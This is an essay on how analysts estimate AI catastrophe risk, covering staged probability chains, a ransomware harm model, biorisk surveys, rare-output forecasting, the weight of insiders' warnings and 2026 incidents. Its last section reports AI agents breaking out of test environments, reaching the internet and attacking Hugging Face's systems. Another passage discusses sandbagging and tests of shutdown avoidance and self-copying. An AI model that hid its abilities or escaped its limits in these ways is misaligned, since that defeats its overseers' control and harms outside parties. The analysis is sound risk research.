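Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave Pascal's mugging its name, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, and so a 2% chance overall. The reasoning was flawed, though Trump's nomination does not by itself refute the 2%. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than 50%.

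The effect can be very large. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI is hard to control, in which case each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, or easy to control, in which case each has a 10% chance. On average each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these averages gives 1.6%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 ≈ 27%

The steps share a cause, like the two pumps that a single flood could stop. If the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the forecaster should give the second step a probability of 82% and each later step about 90%.

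Carlsmith's method allows for this, since each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. But it is hard to imagine having been wrong about several things in a row and then estimate the next step as someone in that world would. The result also depends on which outcome is split into steps. A pessimist could list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that there is a 74% chance of disaster.

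It is still reasonable to multiply the probabilities of the steps. A catastrophe that needs six things to happen is less likely than any one of them, and someone who simply guesses 30% may have forgotten a step. But the accuracy of the result depends on how well the forecaster gives later steps high probabilities when the earlier ones make them likely.

The opposite objection is that a single chain leaves out other routes to the same disaster. Carlsmith's chain covers AI that seeks power, but not people who use AI to make a biological weapon or start a war. If there were three other independent routes, each with a 2% chance, the total would rise from 5.1% to about 10.7%. The chain can also miss some of the ways AI could seize power. For example, AI might do so even if safe AI were only slightly harder to build than unsafe AI, but the third premise would then be false, so the chain would put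 the risk at zero.

### A model of ransomware

Criminals attack companies' computers so often that analysts can start from a record of past attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a six-step method for estimating how much harm AI adds. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Malcolm Murray, the lead author of both, works at SaferAI, a non-profit.

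The team first combined types of attacker, target and method into 560 possible scenarios, then selected nine. In one, criminal groups of about ten people exploit software flaws to break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, lock their computers and demand a ransom.

The second step is to write the harm as a product:

yearly damage = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

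The chance of success is itself a product of other probabilities, as in a fault tree. The team took a standard list of 14 stages in a cyberattack and judged that 11 of them must succeed for this attack to work. Two of those nearly always succeed. If the other nine were equally difficult, each would need a 77% chance of success to give the overall figure of about 10%.

Third, the analysts estimate the inputs for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help.

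| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | Reports on criminal gangs, reduced by several estimated shares |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Estimates of 150, 350 and 400, reached in different ways |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | about 10% | | Case reports, surveys and expert review |

These best guesses imply 200 successful attacks a year. If each did $1 million of damage (a figure chosen only for illustration), the total would be $200 million.

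The estimate of ten groups shows how much judgement goes into such a baseline. The team started with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its makers. It based that total partly on the 193 affiliates that one large gang reportedly had. The next two steps were largely assumptions, that about 200 of the affiliates were groups of the right size and that 40% of those groups attacked companies of the right size. Published surveys suggested that 40% of the remaining groups both stole and locked data, and that 29% of those got in through faulty software, which leaves nine or ten groups.

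The fourth step is to choose a measure of what AI can do. The team used two sets of test problems on which an AI model's score can be measured directly: Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

Fifth, experts estimate what a score means for a real attack. The team invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For example, they estimated how likely a gang would be to get through a given stage if it had an AI model that could solve a particular puzzle but nothing harder. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed the answers with the others and revised them. One scenario needed 50 such estimates from each expert. Some answers suggest that the experts found the task difficult. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of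 the figure without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

In the last step, a computer repeatedly draws a value for every input from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage each time. The spread of results shows how uncertain the total is. Modest changes to several inputs can together produce a large change in the result. Suppose AI raised the number of groups from 10 to 15, each group's yearly attempts from 200 to 300, and the chance of getting through each of the nine difficult stages from 77% to 85%. Successful attacks would increase from 200 to about 1,040 a year.

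Murray and colleagues found that the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. They rightly recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions. The nine specialists worked only on the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five imaginary experts. When the team compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimated increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the AI model's. Risk appeared to fall in two scenarios partly because the AI model gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average.

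The team also tested its review process. It altered three of the twelve baseline probabilities it sent to a specialist and gave false reasons for the new figures. He questioned all three. Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that expert review works, but the evidence is modest because they had warned him that some values might be false. He also called two of the altered figures only "a little high", although the team had raised one from 50% to 85% and the other from 70% to 90%.

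The model exaggerates the risk by assuming that attackers can use AI without any safeguards and that defenders do not improve. But it understates the risk by setting the chance of success by unlisted routes to zero, and it has no baseline for an entirely new type of attack. Its ranges also describe average damage, so it probably gives too little weight to rare, enormous attacks. Taleb made the same complaint about forecasting tournaments.

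The great advantage of a model like this is that events can prove it wrong. If it predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures do not change, its makers know to revise it. They believe the method would also work for biological weapons and for AI that escapes human control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. There are no yearly figures for AI escaping control and disempowering humanity, and because that danger does not exist without AI, there is no baseline to compare it with.

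### Engineered epidemics

Deliberate epidemics are too rare to provide a baseline like the one for ransomware, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the whole probability under different conditions. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), it surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters. They estimated the yearly chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The table gives the specialists' median estimates and the ten-year chance each would imply.

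| Condition | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a team of top virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

Under the safeguards, companies that make DNA to order would have to screen orders and customers, and AI developers would keep their most capable models under their own control and protect them against misuse.

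An official can use these figures to decide how much to spend on the safeguards, which lower the yearly risk by 1.1 percentage points. If each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, that means at least 1,100 fewer expected deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the safeguards would justify spending at least $11 billion a year. Even if the experts had overestimated the benefit tenfold, spending $1 billion a year would still be worthwhile.

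Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test, OpenAI's o3 model appeared to have done so by April 2025. By the experts' figures, the risk without safeguards was therefore already 1.5% a year. However, experts who expected AI to pass the test in the 2030s may have pictured a model that was also much better at many other things, and might give a lower figure for o3. Experience will not settle the question soon, because a year without such an epidemic has a 98.5% chance if the higher figure is right and a 99.7% chance if the baseline is.

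An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is also far smaller than a global catastrophe, which would kill about 800 million. To estimate the chance of the larger event from the chance of the smaller one, an analyst has to assume how quickly epidemics become rarer as they get larger. Under the Pareto formula, a 1.5% yearly chance of the smaller event implies a 1 in 530,000 yearly chance of the larger one if the exponent is 1, and a 1 in 6,000 chance if it is 0.5. Nobody has the data to choose between these exponents for engineered diseases.

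### Predicting rare answers from a small test

Companies test AI models on hundreds or thousands of prompts before release, but users may then send billions a day, so a harmful answer that never appeared in testing can still turn up. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to estimate this risk in advance.

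An AI model can give different answers to the same prompt, so every prompt has some probability of producing a harmful one, even if the model refuses almost every time. The researchers measure this probability for each prompt in a small sample and look at how the highest values rise as the sample grows. They then extend the pattern, much as dike builders use ordinary floods to estimate extreme ones. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, the pattern is

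−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k come from fitting the ten highest values in the sample. In the invented example below, k is about 0.3. Each tenfold increase in prompts then halves the logarithm, which is the same as taking the square root of the probability.

| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
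| 10,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 32% | Forecast |

Someone who tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no harmful answers. They could still predict that, in a release with 100 times as many prompts, at least one prompt would produce a harmful answer about a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models with prompts asking about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the rest must have been wrong by factors of thousands. Many of those forecasts were for probabilities so close to zero that the error would make no practical difference. The method underestimated the probability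 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell-shaped curve.

They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but a model that picks the safe answer in a quiz may not act safely on a real task.

The largest simulated release was about 1,000 times the size of the sample. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends the curve a thousand times further. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, but people who want to misuse a model will look for new ones.

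The chance of a catastrophe depends on how often harmful answers lead to one, so it can't be calculated from even a perfect forecast of the number of harmful answers. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer in every 10 million and receives a billion prompts a day. It would give 100 harmful answers a day, or 36,500 a year. The yearly risk of catastrophe would be about 0.004% if one in a billion of those answers led to one, and about 3.6% if one in a million did. The true fraction depends on how many of the people asking want to kill on a large scale, whether they could carry out the plan, and whether the answer tells them anything they couldn't find elsewhere. One of the test answers in the study, for example, only named household products that people are routinely warned not to mix.

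A low rate of bad outputs is not necessarily reassuring either. An AI model that controls important systems might need to misbehave only once.

### Where the measurements stop

Researchers can now measure how well an AI model does on a test and how often it gives a particular kind of answer, and they can extrapolate that frequency to somewhat larger numbers of prompts. They can also estimate the damage from familiar cyberattacks and update the estimate as new data arrive. Estimates of how much AI adds to that damage still rest mostly on expert judgement, although evidence should accumulate quickly. The baseline risk of engineered epidemics and AI's effect on it are both matters of judgement, as is every premise used to estimate the chance that AI takes power from humanity.

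All these estimates also depend on the tests being accurate. Murray and colleagues point out that testers may fail to bring out everything an AI model can do, or the model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Either problem would make every risk model that relies on the scores too optimistic. If an AI model could hide its abilities, the probability that it was doing so would matter more than any other number in the calculation, and nobody can yet get that probability from a test score.

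## Are warnings of AI catastrophe given too much or too little weight?

Nobody can calculate the chance that AI will take power from humanity, so most people learn of the danger from warnings. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI behave as people intend, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Little evidence supports that figure, but there is now good evidence that AI developers sometimes lose control of their systems. Both the people who treated the figure as a measurement and those who treated it as advertising therefore gave it the wrong weight.

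### Numbers without a track record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against such figures in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar cases, deriving it from a trusted theory, or showing a record of accurate forecasts, and they think all three methods fail for human extinction caused by AI. They republished the essay in 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

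People have compared AI with the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these cases shows whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it. Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids because asteroids obey known physical laws, but the danger from AI depends on inventions and government decisions that nobody can model that way. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and they disagree widely. Even after months of discussion in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

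Narayanan and Kapoor argue with a thought experiment that no track record could show whom to trust. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1% and so exaggerates every rarer danger. The two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score.

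The number is so large because only one question in a hundred is about an event rarer than 1%, and because one forecaster may get easier questions than the other. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 150,000 would be enough. If those questions also all had true probabilities below 1%, about 1,500 would be enough, and an AI model could answer that many. But this would measure skill at forecasting ordinary rare events, and someone good at that may know nothing about AI. The lack of similar cases makes it hard to judge forecasters as well as to make forecasts.

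They also suspect that the logarithmic score's severe penalty for dismissing a real danger encourages high estimates. For example, a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% will get the best average score by saying 5%. This is also the right figure for the cost-loss rule, which depends on the average probability, though it may look inflated.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They favour measures that would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restricting AI development, and think that doing so would probably increase the risk. A reader of the essay asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. An official who rejects a precaution with a break-even probability of 0.2% is acting as if the catastrophe were less likely than that, even if she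 never states a number, and a low estimate such as 0.01% is no better tested than a high one such as 10%.

They answer that anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify it, so they examine only the reasons why estimates might be too high. This is a strong argument against banning companies from releasing AI models openly, because a ban would burden many people who reasonably doubt the danger, but it is a much weaker argument against requiring companies to report accidents. It also leaves out the people a catastrophe would harm, who never agreed to the risk. The philosopher Carissa Véliz shares the doubts about AI forecasts, but she told The Irish Times that the people carrying most of the risk are not making the decisions.

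Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, recommends planning for AI in the same way. This approach avoids false precision, but planners still have to judge which scenarios are plausible enough to prepare for.

### Who joins the field and who profits

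People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then work among others who share that belief. AI as Normal Technology also describes giving a high probability of doom as a way for AI safety researchers to show commitment to the cause.

Most people in a field can be worried simply because worried people are more likely to enter it. Suppose a fifth of computer scientists think AI could be catastrophic, and they are five times as likely as the rest to go into AI safety. They will make up 56% of the field before anyone in it has learned anything new. The number of worried safety researchers is therefore weak evidence of danger. But this selection is not evidence that they are wrong, just as volcanoes are no less dangerous because the people who study them probably worried about eruptions more than most before they began.

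Karger and colleagues found that the tournament participants who were most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. This could push estimates up if people rely partly on what they think their colleagues believe. Suppose a researcher's own evidence suggests 5%, and she averages this with her colleagues' view. If she thinks they say 20% when they say 10%, she will report 12.5% instead of 7.5%, and her colleagues may then raise their own estimates. The tournament did not test whether this happens.

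Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title mostly on questions with deadlines of a year or less, and most things change little in that time. Expecting little change helps with those questions but could be a serious handicap in judging a new technology.

Critics of AI companies suspect that the warnings have a simpler motive, marketing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction can also advertise how powerful the technology is. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, calls the prospect of an AI apocalypse "surprisingly bullish", meaning that it makes investors more optimistic. As early as 2019, OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 because it was supposedly too dangerous to release. According to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*,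 the company eventually released it, and the only result was more curiosity about what OpenAI was building.

Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies that if the warnings are marketing, they are a massive failure. Politicians have responded by calling for hearings and pauses, just as Anthropic and OpenAI need to grow quickly and prepare to sell shares to the public.

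Both sides have a point, because a company gains when people think its product is powerful and loses when they try to stop it. A company's admission that its own models have broken into other people's computers is better evidence of danger than a vague warning about the distant future, because the admission could do the company serious harm while the warning does it little. Companies also have reasons to play the danger down. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says that many executives moderate their language in public and express more fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public statements may understate what their leaders believe.

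### Forecasters who expected slower progress

The best evidence that people take AI too lightly is that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results in AI.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists | Specialists' probability divided by superforecasters' |
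|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. The last column gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress. If the four results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65. But all four probably happened because language models improved faster than most people expected. Anyone who underestimated that improvement would get all four wrong, so the true combined ratio may not be much above 4.

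The way the olympiad question was scored also favours people who expected fast AI progress. The question was when AI would win gold, so it could be scored in 2025 only because AI had already won. If progress had been slow, the question would still be open, and the people who expected a medal soon would not yet have received a bad score.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Specialists in climate technology, like those in AI, expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this time the specialists were wrong. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists also predicted that machines would remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did, while the superforecasters' forecast was 32 times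 too high. So specialists may tend to expect too much progress in their own field, although the AI specialists expected too little.

This record contradicts advice that Narayanan and Kapoor gave before the results were known. They had recommended that anyone who had to use either group's estimates of AI risk trust the superforecasters over the specialists, because earlier research found that specialists forecast less accurately. On the tournament's scored questions, the specialists were no less accurate than the superforecasters.

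Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which such formulas predict well. Taking a group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a reason to trust a panel over any single expert. The most and least accurate participants were equally worried about long-term risks, so the scores do not help in deciding whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

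Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since the tournament. In late 2025, the median expert on the institute's panel predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this score meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved 3 of the 15 between them. With so few problems, the jump in score probably makes the improvement in ability look larger than it was.

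But faster progress does not by itself mean catastrophe, since AI could become very capable and remain under control. In the expert panel's forecasts for 2050, assuming rapid progress raised the median estimate of the risk from 2% to 5%. This roughly suggests that an expert who became certain of rapid progress should multiply her own estimate by about two and a half. That increase could justify an expensive precaution, but it would not make a sceptic expect a catastrophe.

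### What an insider's warning is worth

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had trained AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation in a series of posts that received more than 125 million views. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied with his own estimate.

How far such a warning should move an outsider depends on how likely she would have been to hear it if the danger were small. Suppose she considers two possibilities. If the danger is serious, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next decade, and if it is small, the chance is 0.1%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it is serious. Suppose also that the leading companies employ 5,000 researchers, and that in any year each has a 1 in 200 chance of resigning with a public warning if the danger is serious, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it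 is small. (These numbers are invented.)

Even if the danger is small, the chance that at least one of the 5,000 will warn the public this year is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

| What the outsider learns | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the danger is serious | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 20% | 2.1% |
| At least one of the 5,000 has warned | 1.007 | 20.1% | 2.1% |
| A researcher she chose in advance has warned | 5 | 56% | 5.6% |

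News reports usually give her the information in the second row. So many people could resign that she would almost certainly hear from somebody, so one warning should hardly change her mind. The number of warnings would be more useful. She should expect about 25 a year if the danger is serious and about 5 if it is small, although one resignation can prompt others to speak, as Coxon's prompted Hubinger.

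It also matters what someone gives up to issue a warning. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees must stay for six to own any of their shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Big Technology notes that people who speak out against AI companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Even so, giving up shares is good evidence that he was sincere. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, because a sincerely worried person might resign whether the danger was serious or small.

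A warning deserves more weight if it contains facts that outsiders could not have known. When Roger Boisjoly warned about the space shuttle, he named the joint that would fail and cited damaged seals as evidence. Coxon told reporters that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared what competition might lead it to do, and he said that current models could not cause human extinction. His warning is mostly an argument about the future, which outsiders can judge for themselves.

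Hubinger's "more than 10%" is also weak evidence. He was giving his personal view, not Anthropic's, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out, and few people would choose to lead his team if they thought the danger was negligible. His estimate should not have surprised an outsider who already knew that the median AI researcher gives about 10%. Hubinger and Coxon also worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments, so the outsider should not treat their views as independent evidence.

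But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) for superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), and was "not clearly on track to" do so. The headlines were mostly about his percentage, but this admission deserves more weight because it reflects badly on his employer and few people know more about the subject.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" in the same month, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. He also wrote that the company's internal results had made him more confident that AI could soon help to improve itself at the current pace or faster. That is private evidence about speed from someone whose main job is not safety. But a company seeking investors would also like people to believe this, so outsiders would learn more from the results themselves.

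Warnings can become exaggerated as people repeat them, as the swine flu warning did in March 1976. Hubinger estimated a 10% chance over ten years, but a light-hearted column in The Irish Times attributed the estimate to a "whistleblower" and moved the deadline to the next football World Cup, in 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, Hubinger's estimate would imply about a 4% chance by then. The figure for 2030 should be lower still, since Hubinger and Coxon both think the danger will come from future systems.

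Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction from AI was "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that exchanging such numbers helps people discuss what to do. He describes a computer company that carefully forecast demand for computing power but did not foresee that people would want it in laptops and game consoles. Even with an accurate forecast, the company would not have known what to build. Likewise, an official who knew the correct probability of extinction would still not know which precaution to take.

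### Agents that broke out of their tests

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence of the risk than anyone's probability estimate, because they happened. In July, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of the company Hugging Face while pursuing a goal in an OpenAI test. That month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the internet from test environments three times and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* adds that the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions online during a security test.

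Coxon calls such events "warning shots". They are possible precursors of a catastrophe, and they show that barriers can fail even at companies that take safety seriously, and that AI agents can do real damage when the barriers fail. Anthropic also found that it was creating new test environments so fast that it struggled to keep up with its checks. It froze and overhauled part of that work.

Some of the incidents are more worrying than others. Anthropic had switched off its models' usual safeguards for the tests, and badly configured environments contributed to the breaches. With a mistake like that, even a well-behaved model could attack a real computer because it took it for part of the exercise. The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain this way, because so many agents worked together against an outside company to reach their goal. Outsiders judging whether AI will stay within limits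 that people set should therefore give that attack more weight.

None of this provides a rate of catastrophe. Astronomers can use geometry to estimate how often asteroids hit from how often they narrowly miss, but there is no comparable way to estimate the chance of human extinction from computer break-ins. If there are five such incidents a year and one in a million would lead to a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 0.0005%. If one in a thousand would, it is 0.5%. The incidents don't show which fraction is closer to the truth. The fraction may be almost zero for today's models, since even Coxon thinks they are not capable enough to cause extinction, but it could rise as models improve.

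Nobody should be reassured merely because the incidents ended without a disaster, as NASA's managers were when shuttles returned safely with damaged seals.

AI companies could at least measure how often control fails by recording the number of test runs, every unauthorised action, how far it went and how long it took someone to notice. Three breaches in a thousand runs would be far more worrying than three in ten million, and the public does not know which is closer to the truth. Companies could also see whether repairs helped. If breaches per run fell as models became more capable, that would support the view that ordinary engineering can keep AI under control. If they rose despite the repairs, sceptics would have a good reason to raise their estimates of the risk.
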